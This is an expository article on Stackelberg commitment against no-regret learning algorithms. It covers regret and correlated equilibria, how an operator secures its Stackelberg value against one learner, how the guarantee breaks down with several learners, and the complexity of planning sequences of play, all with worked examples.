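# Stackelberg commitment against several no-regret learning agents

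## Commitment, regret and correlated equilibrium

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a way of playing and the others choose only after learning what it is. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The standard example has two firms competing on quantity, where a firm that can fix its output first, and be believed, can earn more than it would if both chose at once. The classical theory assumes that the followers see the commitment and work out their best reply. In many online markets, the followers are now programs that instead try actions, record the results and gradually favour whatever has worked well. The answer to how much commitment helps against such programs is reassuring when there is only one, but less so when there are several.

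*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case of this kind, in which several sellers on an online marketplace let algorithms set their prices. The marketplace owner sees far more data than any one seller and designs the rules to take what profit it can, and the sellers may not know how it makes its money. Collina and colleagues take the sellers' side and look for algorithms that the owner cannot exploit. A simpler question for the owner is whether announcing a fixed schedule of fees will earn it as much as it would have earned from sellers who reasoned their way to a best reply. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that with one seller it very nearly will. With two or more, the algorithms adapt to each other as well as to the fees, and they can settle into a joint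 pattern that gives none of them a reason to change but earns the owner less than best replies would.

Papers use "leader", "optimizer" or "mediator" for the player who commits. Here we use "operator" for that player and "learners" for the players who adapt.

### The commitment and the follower game

The operator has a finite set of actions $A_0$, and each learner $i$ has a finite set $A_i$. If the operator plays $c$ and the learners play $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$, learner $i$ receives $u_i(c, a)$ and the operator receives $u_0(c, a)$. They play this game for $T$ rounds. A commitment is a mixed strategy $y$ (a probability distribution over $A_0$). The operator announces $y$ at the start and draws a fresh action from it in every round. The learners may know $y$, but they choose their actions without seeing the operator's draw.

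*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show the advantage of committing to a mixed strategy. The operator picks the row, one follower picks the column, and each cell lists the operator's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, Up is better for the operator whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and plays Left, so the operator gets 1. If the operator can commit to Down, the follower switches to Right and the operator gets 2. If the operator instead commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Right is still the follower's best reply, and the operator averages 2.49. Moving the mixture closer to half and half brings the operator's average arbitrarily close to 2.5.

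Once the operator has fixed $y$, its own action is just noise for the learners to average over. Learner $i$'s payoff from a joint action $a$ becomes

$$u_i^y(a) = \sum_{c \in A_0} y(c)\, u_i(c, a).$$

These payoffs define a game among the learners alone, called the follower game $G_y$. With one learner, $G_y$ is just a list of actions and their payoffs. With two or more, it may have many stable outcomes, and the operator's payoff depends on which one the learners reach.

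### Three kinds of regret

A learner in this literature is any rule for choosing actions that does well by a particular backward-looking test. After $T$ rounds, compare what the learner earned with what the best single action would have earned, holding everyone else's play as it was. The difference is the external regret:

$$R_i^{\text{ext}}(T) = \max_{b \in A_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(b, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t) \right].$$

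Here $a_i^t$ is the learner's own action in round $t$, and $a_{-i}^t$ is the actions of all other players, including the operator. A rule is "no-regret" if $R_i^{\text{ext}}(T)/T$ goes to zero or below as $T$ grows, however the others behave.

Internal regret is a stricter test. It measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one action with another only in the rounds where it played the first. In a survey chapter, Blum and Mansour give an investor's example: "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead".

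$$R_i^{\text{int}}(T) = \max_{a, b \in A_i} \sum_{t \,:\, a_i^t = a} \left[ u_i(b, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) \right].$$

Swap regret allows several replacements at once, through any function $\phi$ from the learner's actions to its actions:

$$R_i^{\text{swap}}(T) = \max_{\phi : A_i \to A_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(\phi(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t) \right].$$

With $k$ actions, swap regret is at least as large as internal regret and at most $k$ times as large, so if one vanishes on average, so does the other. This is why many authors use the two names interchangeably. External regret is the special case in which $\phi$ maps every action to the same action, so a rule with vanishing swap regret also has vanishing external regret. A short history of play is enough to show that the converse is false.

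*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 to each player. Suppose two learners alternate between scissors (S) and paper (P) for six rounds, with one playing S whenever the other plays P.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First learner plays | S | P | S | P | S | P | |
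| Second learner plays | P | S | P | S | P | S | |
| First learner earns | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rock in every round would have earned | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rock in place of paper only would have earned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Always playing rock would have earned 0, the same as the actual play. Always playing scissors would have earned −15 and always playing paper −21, because of the ties. The first learner's external regret is therefore zero. Its internal regret is 6, or 1 per round, because whenever it played paper it lost to scissors, and rock would have won. External regret doesn't capture this because always playing rock would do better than the actual play in the even rounds but worse by the same amount in the odd ones. The same is true of the second learner, with the odd and even rounds swapped. Both learners could repeat this pattern for a million rounds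 with no external regret, even though each would miss an obvious improvement in half of them.

Some rules pass either test, but they have to randomize. If a rule is predictable, an opponent can make the chosen action pay 0 and every other action pay 1 in every round. Exponential weights, a standard rule, gives an action a higher probability the more that action would have earned so far. Hartline gives the bound $2h\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ on its average external regret, for $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and $h$. With ten actions, ten thousand rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.03 per round. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) shows how to convert any rule with low external regret into one with low internal regret, in effect by running a separate copy for each action. The corresponding bound on swap regret is $2h\sqrt{k \ln k / n}$, or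 about 0.10 in the same example. The stronger property takes more rounds to achieve, but a program that trades thousands of times a day could easily achieve it. Actual trading programs may or may not have it.

### Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and the Hannan set

In a Nash equilibrium each player randomizes independently, and none can gain by changing its own mixture. If $x_i$ is player $i$'s mixture and $x_{-i}$ the others', then for every player $i$ and every action $b$,

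$$u_i(b, x_{-i}) \le u_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, drops the requirement that players randomize independently. The lecture notes for *NETS 412*, a University of Pennsylvania course on algorithmic game theory, illustrate it with a traffic light. Suppose a driver who goes while the other stops gains 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go each loses 10. There are two Nash equilibria in which one driver always goes and the other always stops. In a third, each goes with probability 1/11, they crash on average once in every 121 meetings, and both average exactly 0. A light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances, gives each an average of 1/2 and prevents crashes. Drivers will obey the light without enforcement, because one who sees red expects the other to go, so going would lose 10 instead of getting 0,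 and one who sees green expects the other to stop, so stopping would forgo a gain of 1.

In general, let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over joint actions. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every pair of actions $a_i$ and $b$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i}) \left[ u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \right] \le 0.$$

That is the red-light reasoning in symbols: given that the draw assigned you $a_i$, no other action does better on average. The Hannan set, whose members also go by the name of coarse correlated equilibria, imposes a weaker condition. For every player $i$ and every action $b$,

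$$\sum_{a} \mu(a) \left[ u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a) \right] \le 0.$$

Here the driver must choose, before seeing the light, whether to obey it, always go or always stop.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is in the Hannan set. Hartline's rock-paper-scissors shows that the three sets differ. In its only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly over the three actions, so they tie a third of the time and average −2 each. Drawing evenly from the six joint actions that are not ties is a correlated equilibrium that pays each player 0 on average. A player told to play paper knows that the other has rock or scissors with equal chance, so paper averages 0, while rock and scissors do worse because they risk a tie. The alternation in the six-round history, half scissors against paper and half paper against scissors, is in the Hannan set but is not a correlated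 equilibrium, because a player told to play paper would do better with rock.

### Where learners end up

The inequalities for the two larger sets have the same form as the regret formulas. Let $z_T(a)$ be the fraction of the first $T$ rounds in which the players chose the joint action $a$. Average internal regret is the left-hand side of the correlated-equilibrium condition evaluated at $z_T$, for the worst pair of actions. Average external regret matches the Hannan condition in the same way.

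Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed regret matching, in which a player switches from its last action to another with probability proportional to its regret for not having always played the second action in place of the first. If every player follows this rule, $z_T$ converges with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria. They also proved that, whatever rules the players use, $z_T$ approaches that set if and only if every player's average internal regret vanishes. Under the weaker condition that every player's external regret vanishes, $z_T$ approaches the Hannan set. When an operator keeps to a fixed mixture, the same convergence holds in the follower game that the mixture induces, even though the operator is not a learner. The later theorem for several learners relies on this.

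These theorems concern only the long-run record of play, and the play itself need never settle down. If two players of Hartline's game take turns best-responding to each other, starting from rock against scissors, they cycle forever through the six joint actions that are not ties. Their record converges to the correlated equilibrium just described, although no single round looks like an equilibrium. The record also need not approach a single point, as long as it gets close to the set of equilibria and stays close.

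The theorems also do not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. One reason is that no known efficient method finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, so simple learning rules cannot be expected to find one quickly. The other is that learners who never communicate still share a history, which Hart and Mas-Colell point out can coordinate them much as a traffic light would. Collina and colleagues give a simple example in which two learners each play action 1 in even rounds and action 2 in odd rounds. Their long-run play is perfectly correlated even though they never communicate.

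### Which equilibrium, and two values with one name

If the followers' reply is not unique, the operator's payoff from a commitment is ambiguous. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, at exactly half and half the follower is indifferent, and the operator gets 2.5 if it plays Right and 0.5 if it plays Left. Optimistic selection assumes the reply that is best for the operator, and pessimistic selection the reply that is worst. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, defines both Stackelberg values for several followers who play a Nash equilibrium of $G_y$:

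$$V^{\text{opt}} = \max_{y} \max_{x \in \text{NE}(G_y)} u_0(y, x), \qquad V^{\text{pess}} = \max_{y} \min_{x \in \text{NE}(G_y)} u_0(y, x).$$

With one follower, the choice between the optimistic and pessimistic versions usually matters little, because the operator can shift its mixture slightly, as with 0.49 and 0.51, to make the reply it wants strictly best. This is probably why papers on a single learner tend to adopt the optimistic version without much comment, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) does. With several followers, a small shift may not help. In the junction example, suppose one of the drivers is a bus and a city earns 1 whenever the bus goes and the car waits. "Bus goes, car waits" and "car goes, bus waits" are both equilibria in which each driver strictly prefers its own action, so both remain equilibria if the payoffs change slightly. If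 the city has no further influence over the junction, its optimistic value is 1 and its pessimistic value is 0.

The same ambiguity affects correlated equilibria, and here the terminology becomes treacherous. D'Andrea introduces the "correlated Stackelberg value" as the worst or best payoff when the learners reply with a correlated equilibrium, and then proves the guarantee for the worst:

$$v_{\text{corr}} = \max_{y} \min_{\mu \in \text{CE}(G_y)} u_0(y, \mu).$$

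When only the learners' external regret vanishes, the corresponding value uses the Hannan set instead of the set of correlated equilibria. This value is never higher than the one for correlated equilibria. Collina and colleagues also use a benchmark based on the Hannan set, but they break ties in the operator's favour, so their benchmark is the operator's best case.

In another line of work, the operator correlates the players' actions itself. In the scheme Conitzer describes, the operator commits to a distribution over joint actions, including its own. Each round it draws a joint action, plays its own part and privately tells the follower what to play. The distribution must make obedience the follower's best choice, and the follower is assumed to obey. With several learners, each receives its own recommendation. The value of the best such scheme could also be called the "correlated Stackelberg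 value", but it is a best case with obedient learners, while D'Andrea's value is a worst case. From here on, "correlated Stackelberg value" refers only to D'Andrea's value, $v_{\text{corr}}$, and "correlated commitment value" refers to the best case.

The correlated Stackelberg value is never above the pessimistic Stackelberg value, because it takes the worst case over a larger set of replies. The correlated commitment value is never below the optimistic Stackelberg value, because the operator could recommend the Nash equilibrium it likes best. Suppose an operator with no moves of its own earns 1 each time Hartline's two players tie. The game has only one Nash equilibrium, so the operator's optimistic and pessimistic Stackelberg values are both 1/3. Its correlated commitment value is also 1/3, since no correlated equilibrium of the game produces ties more often. Its correlated Stackelberg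 value is 0. With a single learner, all four values are the same, except when the learner's best replies are tied.

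## One learner: why commitment secures the Stackelberg value

When a single learner faces a fixed commitment, the average payoff of each of its actions never changes, so a rule with vanishing regret ends up playing the best action in nearly every round. Ties are a problem, because the operator's best commitment usually makes the learner indifferent between the reply the operator wants and some other reply, and an indifferent learner has no regret whichever it plays. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, a learner facing an even mix of Up and Down could play Left forever without regret.

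The remedy that Deng, Schneider and Sivan use in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* is to give up a little value to break the tie. Let $V$ be the operator's optimistic Stackelberg value, and suppose that the learner has no weakly dominated action, a condition explained below. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the operator has a fixed commitment that earns it at least

$$(V - \varepsilon)\,T - o(T)$$

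over $T$ rounds, where $o(T)$ stands for a quantity that becomes negligible next to $T$ as $T$ grows. This holds against every no-regret learner, whether it sees what all its actions would have paid or only the payoff of the one it chose. The operator doesn't need to know which learning rule it faces, or even to watch what the learner does. The theorem generalizes an earlier result about a seller facing one learning buyer.

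### Breaking the tie

Let $y$ be the operator's best commitment and $b$ the reply the operator wants, so that $u_0(y, b) = V$. Since $b$ is a best reply to $y$, no other action gives the learner higher utility, although some may give the same.

The operator needs a second strategy $y'$ against which $b$ is better than everything else by a clear margin $\kappa > 0$:

$$u_1(y', b) \ge u_1(y', a) + \kappa \quad \text{for every } a \ne b.$$

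An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the learner's other actions pays at least as much whatever the operator plays. When $b$ is not weakly dominated, a suitable $y'$ exists. Deng and colleagues prove this with Farkas's lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities, but the minimax theorem for zero-sum games also works. Consider a game in which the operator picks a strategy to maximize $b$'s lead over a mixture of the other actions, and an opponent picks the mixture to minimize it. Every mixture pays less than $b$ against at least one operator action, so the value of the game is positive. The operator therefore has a single strategy that keeps $b$ ahead of all the alternatives at once, and $\kappa$ is the size of the lead.

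Now mix a little of $y'$ into the commitment:

$$y_\delta = (1 - \delta)\, y + \delta\, y'.$$

Against $y$, action $b$ earns the learner at least as much as any other action, and against $y'$ it earns at least $\kappa$ more. Against $y_\delta$ it therefore earns at least $\delta\kappa$ more than any other action, so it is the unique best response.

The regret bound does the rest. In each round where the learner plays something other than $b$, it loses at least $\delta\kappa$ on average compared with playing $b$. If it does this in $N$ rounds (in expectation), then always playing $b$ would have earned it at least $\delta\kappa N$ more. Its expected external regret, $R(T)$, must be at least that large, so

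$$N \le \frac{R(T)}{\delta \kappa}.$$

In every other round the operator earns $(1-\delta)V + \delta u_0(y', b)$. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a wrong reply costs it at most 2. Its total is therefore at least

$$VT \;-\; \delta\,\bigl(V - u_0(y', b)\bigr)\,T \;-\; \frac{2R(T)}{\delta\kappa}.$$

The middle term is the loss from breaking the tie, which the operator can make as small as it likes by choosing $\delta$. The last term is the loss from wrong replies. For any fixed $\delta$, this loss vanishes relative to $T$ because the learner's regret does, so the theorem follows.

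For a finite number of rounds, reducing one of the two losses increases the other, since with a smaller $\delta$ each wrong reply adds less to the learner's regret, which allows more of them. The operator's total loss is smallest when $\delta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{R(T)/T}$, and is then proportional to $\sqrt{T \cdot R(T)}$. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) obtains the same rate and shows that it is essentially the best possible if the operator knows only the learning rule's regret bound.

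### A million rounds of the two-by-two game

Conitzer's game illustrates the trade-off. If the operator plays Up with probability $p$, the learner earns $p$ from Left and $1 - p$ from Right. The operator earns $2 + p$ when the learner plays Right and only $p$ when it plays Left, so the operator loses 2 each time the learner wrongly plays Left. In the proof's notation, $y$ is the even mix of Up and Down, $y'$ is Down, and $\kappa$ is 1.

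Suppose the game lasts a million rounds and the learner's regret is at most 1,000.

| Probability of Up | Learner's loss per wrong reply | Most wrong replies possible | Operator's average if all replies are right | Average it can count on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.000 | 1.998 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 10,000 | 2.450 | 2.430 |
| 0.468 | 0.064 | 15,625 | 2.468 | 2.437 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 50,000 | 2.490 | 2.390 |
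| 0.499 | 0.002 | 500,000 | 2.499 | 1.499 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2.500 | 0.500 |

On paper, 0.49 is better than 0.45, but over a million rounds 0.45 has the better guarantee, and the ideal is about 0.468. An operator that chooses 0.499 to gain the last hundredth could do worse than one that always plays Down.

A regret of 1,000 is realistic here. For exponential weights with two actions, Hartline's bound is about 1,700 over a million rounds. With the learning rate Hartline recommends for that many rounds, the rule would wrongly play Left roughly 42,000 times against 0.49 and 8,300 times against 0.45. The count is so high against 0.49 because the rule starts with even odds and a difference of 0.02 per round builds up slowly in its running totals.

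More rounds reduce the shortfall, but slowly. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it is 10,000 after a hundred million rounds. The best probability of Up is then 0.49, and the operator can count on 2.48. Playing a hundred times as many rounds has cut the shortfall from 0.063 to 0.02.

### Ties the operator cannot break

The theorem is false without the condition on weak dominance, as the following game shows. The operator's payoff is again listed first.

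| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Against Up, the learner is indifferent between Left and Right, so the operator's optimistic Stackelberg value is 1, which assumes the learner picks Right. But Left pays the learner at least as much as Right whatever the operator does, so a learner that plays Left in every round never has any regret, and the operator gets 0. Mixing in some Down makes things worse for the operator, because Left then pays the learner strictly more than Right. The operator can therefore break the tie only towards Left, whereas in Conitzer's game it could break the tie either way.

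The proof needs the condition only for the reply the operator wants, so it still holds if another action is weakly dominated. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) therefore makes a milder assumption, that each learner action is either the unique best reply to some commitment or never a best reply. Zhang and colleagues note that the bad case would have probability zero if payoffs were drawn at random. But market designers choose payoffs deliberately, and their rules often give exactly zero to anyone who stays out or attach the same fee to two options. An operator relying on the theorem should check for such ties.

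### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

The theorem gives a lower bound on the operator's payoff. Depending on the learner, the operator may be able to exceed this bound by changing its play over time instead of sticking to one mixture.

Against a learner with vanishing swap regret, the operator cannot average much more than the Stackelberg value $V$ over a long game. Consider all the rounds in which the learner played $b$, and let $y^b$ be the operator's average mixture in those rounds. If some other action would have done clearly better against $y^b$, the learner would have large swap regret, unless it played $b$ only rarely. So unless $b$ was rare, it is close to a best reply to $y^b$, and the operator's average over those rounds is at most about $V$, since $V$ is the most it can get from any pairing of a commitment with a best reply. The same is true for each of the learner's actions,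 and rare actions have little effect on the overall average, so the bound holds for the whole game. It holds whatever order the operator plays its actions in, and even if the operator reacts to the learner. With several learners of this kind, the most the operator can average is about the correlated commitment value.

Deng and colleagues prove the same ceiling for every no-regret learner in two other cases. One is a constant-sum game, where anything extra for the operator would have to come out of the learner's payoff. The other is a learner with only two actions. Vanishing external regret then implies vanishing swap regret, because the gain from swapping both actions at once is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. In Conitzer's game, therefore, the operator cannot get much above 2.5 in the long run, whatever strategy it uses.

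How long the operator can earn more than the Stackelberg value depends on the game. In Hartline's example, Up gives the operator 1 and the learner 0 against Left, and gives the operator 0 and the learner $\epsilon$ against Right. Down gives both players 0. The Stackelberg value is 0 because any chance of Up makes Right better for the learner. But if the learner's average regret can be as high as $r$, the operator can play Up with probability $r/\epsilon$ while the learner still plays Left. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and an average regret of 0.001, as in the million-round game above, the operator could get 1 per round instead of 0.

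With three actions and a weaker learner, the Stackelberg value no longer limits what the leader can earn. Many standard rules, such as exponential weights, are mean-based, meaning they rarely play an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's. Deng and colleagues use the following game, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, to show how to exploit this.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
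|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, $\epsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The only good outcome for the operator is Down against Right. But if it commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid, and the operator gets −2. If it plays Down half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against either Left or Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose instead that the operator plays Up for 500,000 rounds and then Down for 500,000, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.01. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. A mean-based learner does nearly the same but switches more gradually. The totals below are what each action would have earned.

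| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5,000 | −500,000 | 0 | Left |
| 505,000 | 0 | −495,000 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000,000 | −495,000 | 0 | 0 | |

The operator gets 0 in each of the first 505,000 rounds and 2 in each of the remaining 495,000, an average of 0.99 per round. Mid would have given the learner 1 in each of those later rounds, but its poor payoffs in the first half kept its total below Right's until the very end.

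The learner finishes with a payoff of 0, and no single action would have earned it more, so its external regret is zero even though the operator has manipulated it. Its internal regret is 495,000, the amount it would have gained by playing Mid whenever it played Right. Hartline explains that a rule that controls swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When such a rule switches to Right, it starts a new record in which Mid immediately looks better, so it soon stops playing Right.

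That makes the plan risky. Against a learner with low swap regret, the operator would collect 0 in the first half and close to −2 per round in the second, for an average of about −1. A fixed commitment with a margin is safe against both kinds of learner.

Brown and colleagues work out the most an operator could get from any no-regret learner. This limit is the operator's highest payoff over all joint distributions in which the learner would not gain by switching to one fixed action, and a linear program can compute it. They construct a no-regret algorithm that gives the operator this much, but it is rather artificial. They also give games in which the operator can get no more than the Stackelberg value from mean-based learners, even though the limit is higher.

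### Computing the commitment

If the operator knows the learner's payoffs, finding a good commitment is easy. For each learner action $b$, it looks for the mixture that pays it most among those to which $b$ is a best reply:

$$\max_{y}\; u_0(y, b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_1(y, b) \ge u_1(y, a) \ \text{ for every } a.$$

This is a linear program, solvable in time polynomial in the size of the game. The operator solves one for each learner action and keeps the solution with the highest value. In Conitzer's game, the program for Left has optimal value 1, at pure Up, and the program for Right has optimal value 2.5, at the even mix. To get the margin the theorem needs, the operator requires $b$ to beat every other action by a fixed amount.

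### When the operator does not know the learner's payoffs

The operator usually knows its own payoffs much better than the learner's. A marketplace owner, for example, sees what a seller charges but may not know the seller's costs. Zhang and colleagues show that an operator without this knowledge may be unable to secure the Stackelberg value. They construct two games in which the operator's payoffs are the same and the learner's differ. Whatever method the operator uses, some no-regret learner keeps the operator's payoff below the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the games, even if the operator knows it is playing one of the two. If it knew which one, it could secure the Stackelberg value, so the obstacle is finding out the learner's payoffs. The learner can conceal them because the no-regret condition allows it some regret.

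The operator needs only a good estimate of which commitments lead to which replies, not the learner's exact payoffs. It can stay a small margin away from the estimated boundary, as it did with the tie, and this margin protects against mistakes about the learner as well as speeding up learning. Suppose that in Conitzer's game Right pays the learner 0.9 against Down, but the operator believes it pays 1. The learner now switches to Left once the probability of Up exceeds about 0.474. If the operator committed to playing Up with probability 0.49, it would get 0.49 per round instead of the 2.49 it expected. If it committed to 0.45 instead, the learner would still play Right and the operator would get 2.45.

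Zhang and colleagues show how to get a good enough estimate in two cases where the operator knows something about the learning rule. If the learner has two actions and always shifts toward the one that would have done better in the last round, the operator can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the range where it could lie. If the learner uses mirror ascent, a family of gradual updating rules, and the operator knows the rule's step sizes and underlying formula, it can play each of its own actions for a while and infer the learner's payoffs from how the learner's probabilities change. In both cases, the operator explores for a small share of the rounds and then commits.

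Against other learners, the operator may be able to find the commitment, but only after an extremely long time. Brown and colleagues assume that the learner's regret stays low throughout the game, not only at the end, and that any reply that is ever best is best for more than a tiny fraction of commitments. The operator can then test a commitment by playing it until the learner settles on a best reply. But a mean-based learner weighs its entire history. For a new commitment to make up nine tenths of that history, the operator has to play it for nine times as long as everything before it. Each such test makes the history ten times longer, so ten tests make it ten billion times longer. Brown and colleagues prove that in some games, against a particular mean-based learner, every method needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

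In those games, the operator can find its commitment in polynomial time against any learner with vanishing swap regret. Such a learner is therefore easier to predict than one with a weaker guarantee, though it is harder to exploit. Learning rules that keep regret low over every stretch of rounds, and so forget old history quickly, are also easy to test.

Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, instead set an easier goal, which is to find a commitment that no nearby one clearly beats. Large changes of commitment make tests slow, so their operator changes its average play only slightly each time. Under some regularity conditions on the game, this takes time polynomial in the number of actions but exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the precision. They prove that the exponential dependence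 is unavoidable.

However, a local optimum can be a poor one. In Conitzer's game, pure Up is a local optimum that earns the operator 1. Playing Up slightly less often earns slightly less, because the learner keeps playing Left until the probability of Up falls to a half. An operator that starts at pure Up and takes small steps therefore has no reason to move, even though a more distant strategy earns 2.5. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that local and global optima are worth the same in security games, where a defender spreads guards over possible targets.

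The operator can also save time by using outside information. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, consider an operator with a simulator of the learner or a prediction of its payoffs. They show that with sufficiently accurate advice, the operator can find a nearly optimal commitment in polynomially many rounds in a large set of games where it might otherwise need exponentially many. But the operator has to know that the advice is good, because in general no strategy can guarantee both that it comes close to the Stackelberg value when a payoff prediction is accurate and that its own regret stays low when the prediction is inaccurate.

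### Planning the best sequence

Even an operator that knows the learner's payoffs and exact learning rule may struggle to find the best sequence of play. This problem differs from computing a fixed commitment because the operator has to weigh each action by its effect on all later rounds. In the three-column game, for example, the plan worked because early rounds shaped the learner's later choices.

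Deng and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. A mean-based learner with $N$ actions chooses almost entirely by $N$ running totals, one per action, which are the coordinates of a point. Each operator action moves the point in some direction, and the learner plays whichever action has the largest coordinate. The operator wants the path with the highest average payoff. In the three-column game, the best-known path has two legs, Up for half the rounds and then Down for the other half. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best path in general. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, asked specifically whether a polynomial-time method exists.

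Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that no fast algorithm can always find the best plan against a learner that uses exponential weights, unless P = NP. That would mean that a huge class of problems computer scientists believe to be intractable has fast solutions. The proof starts from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. It also shows that, under the same condition, a fast planner must sometimes fall short of the best plan by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the learner changes its behaviour very slowly.

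In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* to every mean-based learner whose tolerance for lagging actions shrinks fast enough. They build a game from a network in which the operator must "activate" a node before collecting a reward from it, and extra learner actions limit the reward if the operator has activated two linked nodes. A plan with a high payoff would therefore reveal a large set of nodes with no links among them, and it is intractable even to tell whether a network has a large set of this kind or only small ones. The problem stays intractable when the operator can randomize in each round, although randomizing is what makes the one-shot commitment problem easy.

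These are worst-case results about games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. They don't rule out finding good plans in small games, and an operator facing three columns can find one by hand. The results also depend on the two sides having partly shared interests. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in a zero-sum game, the operator can play its best reply to the learner's current mixture in each round, and its total will be within the learner's regret bound of the best any plan could achieve.

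## Several learners: how the guarantee fails

With two learners, a fixed commitment no longer determines each action's average payoff, which also depends on what the other learner does. D'Andrea (*Operations Research Letters*, 2023) uses two small games to show that the one-learner guarantee then fails.

In both games, learner 1 chooses T or B, learner 2 chooses L or R, and the operator has a single action. The learners each earn 1 if they match, at (T, L) or (B, R), and 0 otherwise. Only the operator's payoff, listed first in each cell, differs between the games. This is the first game:

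| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | −1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The operator's optimistic Stackelberg value is 1, because (B, R) is a Nash equilibrium of the follower game. But D'Andrea starts the learners at (T, L). Each learner tracks two internal regrets, one for each way of replacing one action with the other. If exactly one regret is positive, the learner plays the replacement action in the next round. If both are positive, it randomizes. If neither is positive, any choice is compatible with vanishing regret, and D'Andrea has the learners play T and L.

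In the first round, each learner would have lost a point by playing its other action. Neither has positive regret, so they play (T, L) again. The same reasoning applies in every later round, so the operator always gets 0.

The pessimistic Stackelberg value of this game is also 0, since (T, L) is a Nash equilibrium too. One might therefore hope that the operator can at least count on its pessimistic value. D'Andrea's second game rules this out:

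| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

From here on, "the matching game" means this second game. Its three Nash equilibria are the two matches and one in which each learner tosses a fair coin. The operator gets 0 at either match. When the learners toss coins, (T, R) and (B, L) each occur a quarter of the time, and the operator's payoffs from them cancel out. Both Stackelberg values are therefore 0. Yet the learners can cycle through (T, L), (B, R) and (B, L) forever, which gives the operator −1 in every third round and an average of −1/3. The table shows the running totals of the learners' internal regrets over two cycles.

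| Round | Joint action | Operator gets | Learner 1: T to B | Learner 1: B to T | Learner 2: L to R | Learner 2: R to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (T, L) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (B, R) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (B, L) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | (T, L) | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | (B, R) | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | (B, L) | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

No entry is ever positive. The learners fail to match only in rounds 3 and 6, and each could have done better there. But learner 1 played B in those rounds and also in rounds 2 and 5, where B was right, so replacing B with T throughout would have gained two points and lost two. The same is true of learner 2 and L, which was right in rounds 1 and 4. Since each learner has only two actions and no internal regret, it has no external or swap regret either, so demanding a better class of learner would not help the operator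 here.

### The step that breaks

The one-learner proof breaks a tie by adjusting the commitment slightly so that the reply the operator wants becomes "the unique best response" (*Strategizing against No-regret Learners*). Every other reply then adds to the learner's regret, which limits how often the learner can choose one.

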